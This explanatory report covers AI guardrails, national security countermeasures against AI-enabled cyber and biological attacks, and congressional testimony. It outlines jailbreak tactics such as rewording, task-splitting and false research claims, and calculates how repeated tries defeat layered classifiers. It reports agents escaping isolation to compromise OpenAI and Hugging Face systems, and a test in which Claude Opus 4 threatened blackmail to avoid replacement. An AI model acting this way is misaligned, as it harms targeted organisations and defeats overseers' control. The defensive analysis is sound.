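# Safety Guardrails and National Security Countermeasures Against AI-Enabled Threats

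## Guardrails, countermeasures and the threats they address

Safety guardrails and national security countermeasures are two kinds of protection against people who use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to attack computer systems or help make weapons. A guardrail is a measure that a developer builds into an AI model, or into the service through which people use the model, to prevent dangerous use. For example, the developer may train the model to refuse certain requests or limit who may use it. A countermeasure, such as repairing faulty software faster or stockpiling vaccines, lies outside the model and makes an attack harder, reveals it sooner or reduces the damage.

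In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that someone had asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The research aimed to alter how the virus spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's guardrails blocked the request, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026). If the applicant had instead written the plan unaided and ordered genetic material from a company that makes DNA to order, a countermeasure called DNA synthesis screening would apply. The company compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms, checks who the customer is, and can refuse the order. The screening works the same way whether the customer consulted Claude, another model or a textbook.

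### An attack in five stages

In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker obtains a capable model, gets help from it, prepares the attack and carries it out. Afterwards, the victims recover. Guardrails apply while the attacker is obtaining the model and getting help from it, and countermeasures apply from preparation through recovery.

A developer can keep a model's dangerous capabilities from the public by giving them only to vetted users, an arrangement known as trusted access. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Attackers who are refused access can still look for a model that anyone can download, or try to steal a restricted one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found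 no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025.

Once the attacker has access to a model, the developer's defense is to deny help. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Many services add classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Staff can also close the accounts of users whose requests form a suspicious pattern. Users sometimes get past these defenses by rewording the question, splitting it into steps that look harmless, or claiming to do legitimate research. Guardrails can also block legitimate activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable general model, could mistake legitimate activity for misuse and halt it, including work unrelated to security.

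At the preparation stage, the attacker needs things that a chatbot cannot supply. A biological weapon requires genetic material or a live pathogen, laboratory equipment and considerable manual skill. DNA synthesis screening aims to restrict access to the genetic material. A cyberattack requires an unrepaired flaw in the target's software or a stolen password. An organization that has already installed the repair (the "patch") and requires a second proof of identity at login gives the attacker far fewer ways in.

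If the attack goes ahead anyway, defenders try to contain it. Network segmentation divides an organization's computers into separate sections so that an intruder in one cannot move freely into another. Backup systems keep essential services running while staff isolate the infected machines. The biological equivalents are networks that detect unusual pathogens early, followed by contact tracing and quarantine.

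Recovery depends on what the victims put aside beforehand. A hospital that keeps copies of its data offline can rebuild its systems without paying a ransom, and a country with stocks of vaccines and antibiotics can start treating people at once. The difficulty is that someone generally has to pay for countermeasures before the stage at which they take effect. For example, the vaccine capacity needed during recovery has to exist long before anyone knows which disease it will be used against.

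### Why cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, including influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud. Yet most proposals for protection concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological or chemical weapons, mainly because of the expertise these require. Few people have the skills to break into a well-defended network or produce a pathogen, and that scarcity has been a kind of protection. A model could erode it by gathering scattered information, fitting it to a particular task and explaining why an experiment failed. The possible damage is also greater, since a single success can harm people far beyond the original target. Companies test their models for much the same threats. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of testing practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium,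 identifies the capabilities of concern as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of autonomous behavior.

Some other harms need a different remedy. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes the science as comparatively mature but says the field lacks common standards and wider adoption of existing methods.

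The weapons cases are harder to measure because the question is how much AI adds. Researchers call this uplift, meaning the increase in a person's ability to carry out a harmful task when using AI, compared with other available tools. An uplift study typically gives one group a model and another group only the internet, sets both the same task, and compares the results. Since making an actual weapon for research could breach national law or the Biological Weapons Convention, the tasks are usually harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. A high score on a knowledge test is not the same as uplift. One model has outperformed virologists at diagnosing a failed laboratory procedure, but a novice using such a model may still lack the necessary equipment, regulated materials or manual skill.

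Uplift can also be beneficial. Attackers and defenders both need to find software flaws, so the Frontier Model Forum tells companies to weigh the benefit to defenders when they decide how tightly to restrict a model's cyber capabilities. Biology presents the same conflict, because knowledge that helps someone make a weapon may also help someone design a vaccine.

### Misuse and models that act without authorization

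Everything above concerns misuse, where a person or a state deliberately uses a model to cause harm. A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of cyber capabilities with reduced safeguards when its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

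Much of the protection against misuse does not work in a case like this. Vetting customers does not help when the user is the developer, and a classifier that looks for malicious requests may find none. Some countermeasures, such as patching servers and segmenting networks, still apply unchanged because they hinder an intruder whether or not a person is directing it.

Proposals differ on whether to cover both misuse and misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers them in separate sections. OpenAI designed the safeguards on Astra for both. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that ideas circulating in Congress include independent evaluation of models, which could address either danger, and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their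 systems after a breach. A law that covered only misuse would not apply to the Hugging Face incident.

### Frontier models and open-weight models

Most proposed rules for developers apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since "most capable" is hard to write into a statute, bills define the term by the computing power used in training, by cost or by the developer's revenue. These proxies are convenient, but they are becoming less accurate measures of capability. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model's abilities also depend on how much computing power a user spends when running it and on the software that others build around it. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw, the first such find by an agent of this type. A developer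 that tests only the bare model before release can therefore miss abilities it will have when others add software or use more computing power.

Guardrails are even harder to maintain on open-weight models. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Researchers and small companies benefit greatly, because they can adapt a model to a minority language, inspect it for faults, or use it on confidential data without sending that data to anyone. But publication can't be undone, and a modest amount of further training can remove a model's refusals. An attacker who runs the altered model on a private machine also avoids all classifiers and monitoring teams. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is one guardrail that partly withstands retraining. The International AI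 Safety Report cites research in which this method resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defenses added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If so, restricting a capability in the leading models delays attackers but may not do much more.

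### Defense in depth and societal resilience

The usual answer to imperfect protections is defense in depth, which combines several layers so that when one fails the others still stand. Its benefit depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose that trusted access, a classifier and DNA synthesis screening would each stop 80 percent of attempts (an invented figure). If they fail independently, only 0.8 percent of attempts (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get through all three. But an attacker who downloads an open-weight model avoids both trusted access and the classifier, so only the screening remains and 20 percent of such attempts get through.

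So the layers need to fail for different reasons, which is the best argument for having countermeasures as well as guardrails. Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, take a similar view of biological weapons. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, they say no single safeguard is enough and propose restricting access, screening the materials for a weapon, detecting misuse, and using deterrence and response. The Singapore Consensus has also moved in this direction. Its 2025 edition had three parts, on assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition added a fourth, on societal resilience, as incidents of misuse and malfunction mounted.

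The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, covers that idea most fully. It defines societal resilience as a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb it while keeping essential services running, recover, and adapt so that the next shock does less damage. Resistance corresponds roughly to the stage at which an attacker prepares, and absorption to the stage at which the attacker carries out the attack. Adaptation is easy to neglect, and includes reporting incidents so that other organizations can close the same gap, and strengthening the rules that failed.

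Resilience in one sector can depend on another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a hospital with excellent backups might also be disrupted if its electricity supplier had none.

How well these measures would work against AI-enabled attacks is much less certain. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on this, and their examples come from emergencies that didn't involve AI. That is a reason for caution about any particular measure, but it gives little reason to think that backups and vaccines would stop working against attackers who use AI. Funding is another difficulty, because everyone shares the benefits of resilience and any one company or agency therefore has reason to spend too little on it. The UK AI Security Institute's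 grants for protecting societal systems come to at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion is far larger than the grants, but it also covers other causes.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice seeking a biological weapon. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework. By September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had placed the model at that level, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected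 systems without a person guiding each step. On September 3, the company released Astra broadly with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

These are a developer's judgments of its own product, and the developer has commercial reasons to call its model powerful. But results outside the laboratory also suggest that such models are powerful. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes for Firefox flaws that OpenAI's researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. By early December, several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, without agreement on which ideas should become law.

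The debate includes five positions. Advocates of stronger guardrails want developers to stop models from giving dangerous help, before an attacker can prepare anything. Others want government to test frontier models before release, so that the company selling a model is not the only judge of its dangers. Proponents of cyber defense want to find and repair flaws on a large scale before attackers catch up. Proponents of biological defense favor screening, early detection and vaccine capacity, which would help against an outbreak of any origin. Critics object that these plans protect against human attackers but not against models that people may fail to control.

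## What witnesses have asked legislators to do

In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He asked Congress to secure the supply of advanced chips, require new models to pass safety tests before release, and fund research on how to test them.

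Later witnesses have repeated these requests. In 2025, however, Anthropic's witnesses still wanted the government to test models, but none of them asked Congress to require models to pass before release. They also spoke at length about China.

### Who testified, and what they stood to gain

Anthropic supplied much of the 2025 testimony. Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, testified before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, addressed a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on December 2 (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, testified on December 17. His statement is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), along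 with that of Royal Hansen, Google's vice president for security engineering.

On the same day, Jassi Pannu (2025), a doctor and senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, addressed a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*. Matthew McKnight, whom the database *Congressional Witnesses* lists as general manager of Ginkgo Biosecurity, also answered the subcommittee's questions.

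Several of Anthropic's requests would also serve its business interests. It competes with Chinese developers, who would find it harder to train models without American chips. It also supplies Claude to American intelligence agencies, and Clark asked Congress to speed up such purchases. These requests could still be good policy, and Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue. In September 2025, it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. But Chhabra wanted Congress to consider a law extending that rule to the whole industry, which would also stop competitors from picking up the customers Anthropic had turned away.

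Google sells cloud computing and security tools of the kind Hansen recommended. McKnight's parent company, Ginkgo Bioworks, had just announced a $47 million federal contract to build an automated laboratory. Pannu had no product to sell, though one of her recommendations draws on a system for classifying dangerous data that she and her colleagues devised.

Industry witnesses were just as prominent the following summer. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Jack Cable of Corridor Security and the policy analyst Matthew Guariglia as witnesses at a June 4, 2026, House hearing on advanced models and critical infrastructure. Joyce's employer develops models and sells protection against attacks, Meserole's organization represents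 developers, and Cable runs a security company, so only Guariglia came from outside the industry.

### Giving the government the means to test models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates AI models. Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement in August 2024 that lets CAISI test Claude for dangerous capabilities before and after release. The government learns what the newest models can do, and Anthropic gets help from people who know how hostile states operate. According to Clark, the company keeps full control over whether and when it releases a model. A worrying result may therefore put pressure on Anthropic but doesn't oblige it to act.

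In June, Clark asked the government to invest in this capacity without saying how. He was more specific that September in his written answers to committee members, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025). He asked for a law making CAISI permanent, staff who combine technical skill with knowledge of national security, and more access to classified computers, but named no sum for any of these. Permanence was a reasonable request because CAISI, which began as the AI Safety Institute, had already changed its name and mission once. The classified computers would help keep the tests secret, which matters because a developer that knows the questions in advance can prepare a model for them and earn a reassuring result.

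Graham made much the same request to the House Committee on Homeland Security. He argued that the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy know more than any company about how an adversary would exploit a model. He added that CAISI's tests let Anthropic launch its products faster and with more confidence. Graham also wanted transparency standards, under which the largest developers would disclose how they assess and reduce national security risks, how they test, and what they find. He described these standards as a light-touch way to encourage good practice, which leaves open whether a developer that disclosed nothing would face a penalty.

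Clark wanted the tests to cover more than misuse. He described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some versions, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive kept it running. Anthropic had designed the situation to be extreme, and Clark said nobody had yet seen such behavior in ordinary use. He still asked for federal tests to detect it, a year before the Hugging Face incident.

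Clark also acknowledged the limits of testing. Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular cue appears, suggests that tests can miss some dangers. Clark concluded that the public needs to be able to trust developers. The same research could equally support giving the government a right to inspect how a company trains its models, since testing the finished product may not be enough.

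Representative Haley Stevens asked whether Congress should consider guardrails or licenses for openly published models when national security is at risk. Clark answered that the government should be able to test every frontier model, open or proprietary, foreign or domestic. He didn't say whether he favored licensing. The difference matters because an openly published model can't be withdrawn if a later test finds it dangerous.

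### Keeping chips and models from China

All three Anthropic witnesses asked for strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Graham used an example to connect these controls to guardrails on American models. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Because the attackers depended on an American model, the company could see what they were doing, close their accounts and warn the targets. Graham argued that if they'd had an equally capable Chinese model, nobody on the American side could have watched them. On this view, export controls keep guardrails useful by leaving attackers with few good alternatives to American models.

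A weak point in this argument is that the attackers had already got past Claude's guardrails, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic stepped in. Being able to watch an attack is valuable, but much less valuable than preventing one.

Chhabra made the most detailed requests on exports:

- **Chips.** The government should continue to withhold Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China and refuse to sell anything close to them in performance, including chips in the class of the older H200.
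- **Chipmaking equipment.** Allied countries should match American restrictions, and Chinese factories should lose access to components and repairs as well as new machines. Chhabra considered this the most durable form of control, because a buyer can smuggle or stockpile finished chips but would struggle to reproduce the machinery that makes them.
- **Remote access.** A Chinese company that can't buy chips can rent them through a cloud service, or set up a subsidiary in another country and use an American model from there. Chhabra wanted Congress and the administration to close these routes.

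The first request soon suffered a setback. At the December 17 hearing, Representative Shri Thanedar complained that President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China.

Controls also need people to enforce them. Clark supported a proposal to give the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export rules, $303 million, the same amount the president requested in his budget. He cited a $390 million scheme based in Singapore to send servers to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The $303 million is the only sum that any of these witnesses attached to a request, and it would not pay for model testing or defenses against an attack.

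Chhabra's remaining proposal was for the United States and its allies to agree on voluntary standards for "trusted AI", much as the first Trump administration had done for telecommunications equipment. The standards would urge developers to test models before release and publish the results. Chhabra expected this to make customers in allied countries favor American models more strongly. A Chinese developer that ignored the standards would lose only those customers.

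### Sharing warnings and equipping defenders

The attack on the 30 organizations was also a reason for Graham's request for better sharing of threat information. The attackers told Claude they were running legitimate security tests and divided the work among many accounts, so that each piece looked harmless on its own. All the accounts were on Anthropic's platform, yet the company still needed up to two weeks to detect the campaign. If attackers spread the pieces across models from several companies, no single company could see the whole attack.

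Graham asked the House Committee on Homeland Security for stronger channels between developers and the government, like those that operators of critical infrastructure use. Anthropic already exchanges technical warning signs with some other developers under private agreements.

The legal basis for such channels was in doubt. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal liability when they share data about threats, was due to expire the month after the hearing. Thanedar wanted Congress to extend it for ten years. Representative Bennie Thompson pointed out that the federal cybersecurity agency had lost hundreds of employees that year. Companies' warnings do little good if the agency has too few people to act on them.

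Graham's third request was for industry to give defenders access to capable models. Anthropic has released a tool that checks a program for security flaws and can suggest repairs before the program goes into use. Hansen also focused on helping defenders, explaining that an attacker needs to find only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything all the time. He argued that AI could reverse this advantage by finding and repairing flaws on a scale that people can't manage. Google first built Big Sleep, an agent that finds flaws, and then CodeMender, which writes repairs and checks its own work. Hansen expected automatic repair to be the most significant advance in security for many years.

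But Hansen also said that the vast majority of successful attacks exploit old systems, which makes the problem partly one of money and maintenance. A small hospital may know that its software is out of date but have nobody to replace it. Hansen wanted industry to adopt security standards, and he offered Google's voluntary Secure AI Framework, whose recommendations include monitoring the inputs and outputs of AI systems for signs of misuse. He didn't ask Congress for funds or deadlines that would help get old systems replaced.

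Eddy Zervigon, who testified with Hansen and Graham, warned that hostile states are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later with a quantum computer. Zervigon, whose company, Quantum XChange, sells stronger encryption, urged federal agencies to start installing it immediately.

Clark thought that the government should use far more AI itself, especially in the intelligence agencies. He asked for three changes to the way agencies buy it:

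- Officials should approve a family of models once, so that agencies needn't wait months for permission to use each new version.
- Agencies should be able to buy directly from developers, since going through intermediaries adds between 4 and 24 months.
- Budgets should separate AI services from hardware.

Under Clark's proposal, nearly every federal employee who handles text, images, audio or video would eventually have an AI assistant. He argued that this would help security because agencies that use AI will respond faster to threats and better understand how adversaries might use it. That is plausible for an analyst tracking hackers, but for most of the office work he wanted to automate, the benefit would be productivity, which hardly counts as a countermeasure.

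### Biological models, data and DNA

Public discussion of AI and biological weapons tends to concern chatbots that explain laboratory procedures and so might increase the number of people who can make a weapon. Pannu thought that the danger from biological models had received too little attention. Developers train these models on DNA sequences, protein structures and similar data, and scientists use them to design proteins or predict how a virus will evolve. The models might also make a weapon more dangerous, for instance by helping a specialist design a virus that evades immunity from vaccines.

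Pannu said current biological models have significant limitations. However, researchers had recently used one to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and had produced working viruses from the designs. She also said developers often release such models without basic safety assessments.

Pannu asked Congress to give CAISI the authority to decide which biological capabilities are dangerous enough to need oversight, and enough staff to revise the list at least every six months. CAISI would also work out how to evaluate the models before developers build them and again before they release them. Developers would face restrictions based on the results. For example, the rules might forbid the developer of a general model for designing functional viruses from publishing its code or weights. Anthropic's witnesses did not ask for rules this strict for their own models,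 although Pannu's proposal would cover only a small group of specialized models.

Pannu next asked for controls on the narrow set of biological models' training data that could be especially useful to someone designing a weapon, such as detailed records of how genetic changes in pandemic pathogens alter their behavior. She and her colleagues have proposed five levels of control, from BDL-0 for ordinary data to BDL-4 for the most dangerous. Approved researchers would work with the most sensitive data inside secure computer systems. Scientists already accept comparable limits on health records. She wanted the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to turn the proposal into a formal framework soon, because data can't be recalled once others have copied it.

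Pannu also saw a gap in the rules for laboratories. Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) assume that a researcher has chosen each genetic change in an experiment, so a safety committee can judge the risk from what the researcher intends to do. When an AI model generates the design, there may be no one who chose each change or knows what it will do. Pannu asked Congress to require the NIH to specify when a human expert must review such designs. She also wanted to replace recommended safety practices with explicit requirements that laboratories must meet to receive federal research funding.

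Her most concrete request was for compulsory DNA synthesis screening. More than 30 leading suppliers have promised to check their orders and customers, but a supplier that doesn't screen can charge less. The Biden administration required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump promised a replacement for that rule within 90 days and called for a law covering buyers without federal money. The replacement was well overdue by December.

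Pannu asked Congress to write that law and put one department in charge of enforcing it. The law would cover companies that make synthesis machines as well as those that sell DNA, since a laboratory with its own machine needs suppliers less. She repeated the point when Representative Russ Fulcher asked what Congress should do, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025).

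Pannu also expected private companies to invest too little in biological defense. She suggested that the government consider paying for AI that detects outbreaks early from wastewater and other data, or helps develop better materials for reusable masks. McKnight described a similar detection system in his answers to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, but did not ask for a new law in them. Ginkgo takes samples from places such as airports, reads the DNA in them, and uses AI to identify pathogens and estimate whether someone has engineered them.

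### The requests compared

The table lists testing as a guardrail because its results show a developer where a model needs protection. It also lists controls on biological data as guardrails because they limit what a model can learn. It lists export controls on chips as countermeasures.

| Date | Witness | Employer | Guardrails requested | Countermeasures requested | Compulsory or voluntary | Sum named |
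|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 25, 2025 | Clark | Anthropic | More federal testing at CAISI; export limits on some model weights | Tighter chip export controls; wider government use of AI | Export controls compulsory; existing testing agreement voluntary | None |
| September 10, 2025 (written answers) | Clark | Anthropic | Permanent CAISI with expert staff and classified computers | Stronger chip controls and enforcement | Export controls compulsory; no stated duty on developers to submit models | $303 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security |
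| December 2, 2025 | Chhabra | Anthropic | Limits on Chinese companies' access to frontier models; tests before release, with published results | Controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power | Access limits and export controls compulsory; testing standards voluntary | None |
| December 17, 2025 | Graham | Anthropic | A legal basis for CAISI testing; disclosure by the largest developers | Sharing of threat information; AI tools for defenders; chip controls | Export controls compulsory; existing tests voluntary; disclosure unclear | None |
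| December 17, 2025 | Hansen | Google | Industry standards for secure AI | AI tools that find and repair software flaws | Voluntary | None |
| December 17, 2025 | Pannu | Johns Hopkins University | CAISI oversight of the riskiest biological models; limits on access to dangerous data | DNA synthesis screening; safety review of AI-generated designs; investment in biological defense | Screening compulsory; laboratory safety rules a condition of federal funding | None |

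### Where the witnesses agree and where they part

Nearly all the witnesses wanted someone to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and Clark, Graham and Pannu all wanted CAISI to do more of this testing. Their agreement is limited, because the usefulness of a test depends on how its results are used. Pannu wanted bad results to trigger restrictions. Anthropic's witnesses wanted the government to know more but said little about what it should do if it learned that an American company was about to release a dangerous model.

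The witnesses also differ on whom the law should bind. Anthropic wanted firm rules for companies that export chips or serve Chinese customers, but mostly voluntary testing of its own models. Graham's disclosure standards could be an exception if Congress made them compulsory. Hansen asked for no legal duties. Pannu was more willing to burden her own field, asking for limits on biologists' data and stricter conditions on their funding.

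The witnesses' proposals differ most in which attacker they plan for. Export controls target rival states that want to build powerful models, but they would do little to stop a criminal who downloads an existing one. DNA synthesis screening applies to both terrorists and careless researchers, but it can't protect a hospital's computers. Faster software repair would protect those computers against criminals and foreign states, but only if someone pays the hospital's staff to install the repairs.

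## The case for stronger guardrails on the models

A guardrail applies to everyone who uses the model and requires no action from hospitals, whereas a software patch protects only the hospital that installs it. Advocates of stronger guardrails therefore think misuse is cheapest to stop at the developer. The developer trains a classifier once and then runs it on each request, which takes little computing power. Neither cost rises with the number of hospitals, banks and water utilities an attacker might target.

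Stronger guardrails most benefit the organizations least able to defend themselves. Small operators in water, energy, health care and local government often have outdated protection, but many used to be hardly worth a skilled attacker's time. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, expects that to change as AI automates more of the work of an attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether anyone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. This argument leaves out the attacker's skill and the target's own defenses.

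The case for guardrails is limited because they apply only to users of the model that has them. A competitor may build an equally capable model with weaker protection, or copy one through distillation, which is training a model on another's answers. Meserole warned that the copy acquires the abilities without the safeguards. If its makers publish it, anyone can use those abilities without restriction.

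### A dangerous request, layer by layer

A vaccine researcher or someone building a weapon might ask a chatbot why an attempt to grow a respiratory virus failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, lists this kind of help as an example of what the company restricts for ordinary users.

The service first checks the account's record, such as whether it has verified the holder's identity or flagged the account after earlier requests. When OpenAI judges an account to be higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of requests, including most cyber work that could serve either attack or defense, which other users can get help with.

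Next, an input classifier checks the question. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a list that permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to generate thousands of sample questions and answers for training the classifier. When a new threat appears, the developer can amend the list and generate new samples. OpenAI uses two classifiers. A fast one checks only whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity, and if it does, a slower one assesses how dangerous the content is.

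If the question gets through, the model may still refuse, because its developer has trained it on examples of requests to decline. It may instead give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details. A jailbreak is wording designed to get past this training. With its other safeguards switched off, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had built the set to defeat earlier models, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

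An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the classifier updates its score after each token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if the score gets too high. Astra also has classifiers that monitor the model's internal calculations. If these resemble the patterns that precede harmful content, the service pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it.

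Monitoring across conversations is meant to catch work that an attacker has split into harmless-looking pieces. The group that used Claude against about 30 organizations split its work this way. Monitoring is harder when another company builds an app on the model, because all of the app's users can look like one customer. App makers that use OpenAI's models can attach a code identifying the user to each request, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

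The last step is to close the account. OpenAI reviews suspicious accounts automatically, and sometimes staff review them too. Before banning a user, the company may add monitoring, tighten the account's limits or suggest that the user apply for vetted access. It calls this kind of enforcement "a coarse tool" because some of the people it affects will be doing valuable defensive work.

OpenAI worries less about a single biology answer getting past its safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Each step gives the layers of safeguards another chance to catch the attempt. That reasoning is weaker for cyberattacks, where an attacker may need only one working exploit (a method of using a software flaw to break in).

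### Filtering what the model learns

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the text before training a model on it. Typically, a classifier flags documents that would mainly help someone make a weapon, and the developer discards them. This leaves less for a jailbreak to extract. The material is still missing if someone steals or downloads the model, so the tenfold gain in resistance to harmful retraining that Bengio and colleagues cite matters most for open-weight models.

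Filtering training data may remove papers that vaccine researchers need. A model that can search the web may also find documents that its developer left out. The method suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can remove papers on a few dangerous pathogens and still have a good general assistant, but finding security flaws takes skills close to those of ordinary programming, which customers pay for. In its account of Astra's training data, OpenAI mentions filtering to reduce personal information but doesn't mention removing dangerous biology.

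Pannu's proposal to restrict access to the riskiest biological data would act earlier than filtering training data, since developers couldn't train on data they never had. It would also cover developers who have no interest in filtering.

### Trusted access and protection of the weights

Strict guardrails would stop many of the people best placed to repair software, so developers make exceptions for users they have vetted. OpenAI runs separate trusted access programs for cybersecurity and biology. In the cybersecurity program, organizations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals verify their identity. Members must also turn on extra account security to use the main tier, Daybreak Blue. Anthropic has also relied on vetting in its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

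Astra completes far more cybersecurity tasks for users with Daybreak Blue than for those with ordinary access. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has to write a program proving that a flaw is exploitable, which defenders need to decide what to repair first. Astra completed 2.4 percent of these tasks with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, completion rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. In a separate test of advanced cyber requests, however, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent even with Daybreak Blue.

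Those figures are good evidence that a developer can widen access without removing every restriction, but they also show that much depends on the vetting. A security worker at a small firm who hasn't joined the program gets almost no help with the first task, while a criminal who takes over a member's account gets a great deal. OpenAI plans for trusted users' accounts being compromised, and keeps monitoring these users after admitting them.

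All the layers around a conversation work only if the developer controls the model. A thief who copies the weights escapes them, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. OpenAI therefore encrypts saved versions of Astra and limits who can access them. It also restricts the data that can leave its systems, which helps because a large model's weights are a very large file, and runs a program to identify employees who might help a thief.

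### Illustration: three layers and a thousand tries

Suppose a hypothetical service has three layers of safeguards that fail independently, and each stops 90 percent of the dangerous requests that reach it. As in the earlier example of defense in depth, the shares that get through multiply, so 0.1 percent of dangerous requests would get past all three layers (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

A guardrail that blocks 99.9 percent of attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

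In reality the layers aren't independent, because developers often train them on similar examples and they tend to fail on the same requests. In the worst case, all three would miss the same 10 percent of requests. A hundred times as many would then get through as with independent layers, and the second and third layers would add nothing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such overlap at Anthropic. Two classifiers built from separate language models ranked jailbreak attempts more similarly than did a classifier and a "probe", a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. OpenAI also tries to reduce the overlap by training Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers.

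The tries aren't independent either. An attacker who sends 1,000 slight variations of one request may fail every time for the same reason, so the real chance could be well below 63 percent. But an attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it, and each later try is far more likely to succeed. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field.

Closing accounts also lowers an attacker's chance of success. If the developer closes an account after 20 blocked requests, that chance is only about 2 percent per account, and the attacker needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 tries. This is a reason for account checks as well as better classifiers, because a ban achieves little if new accounts are free and anonymous.

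### Illustration: ten malicious requests in a million

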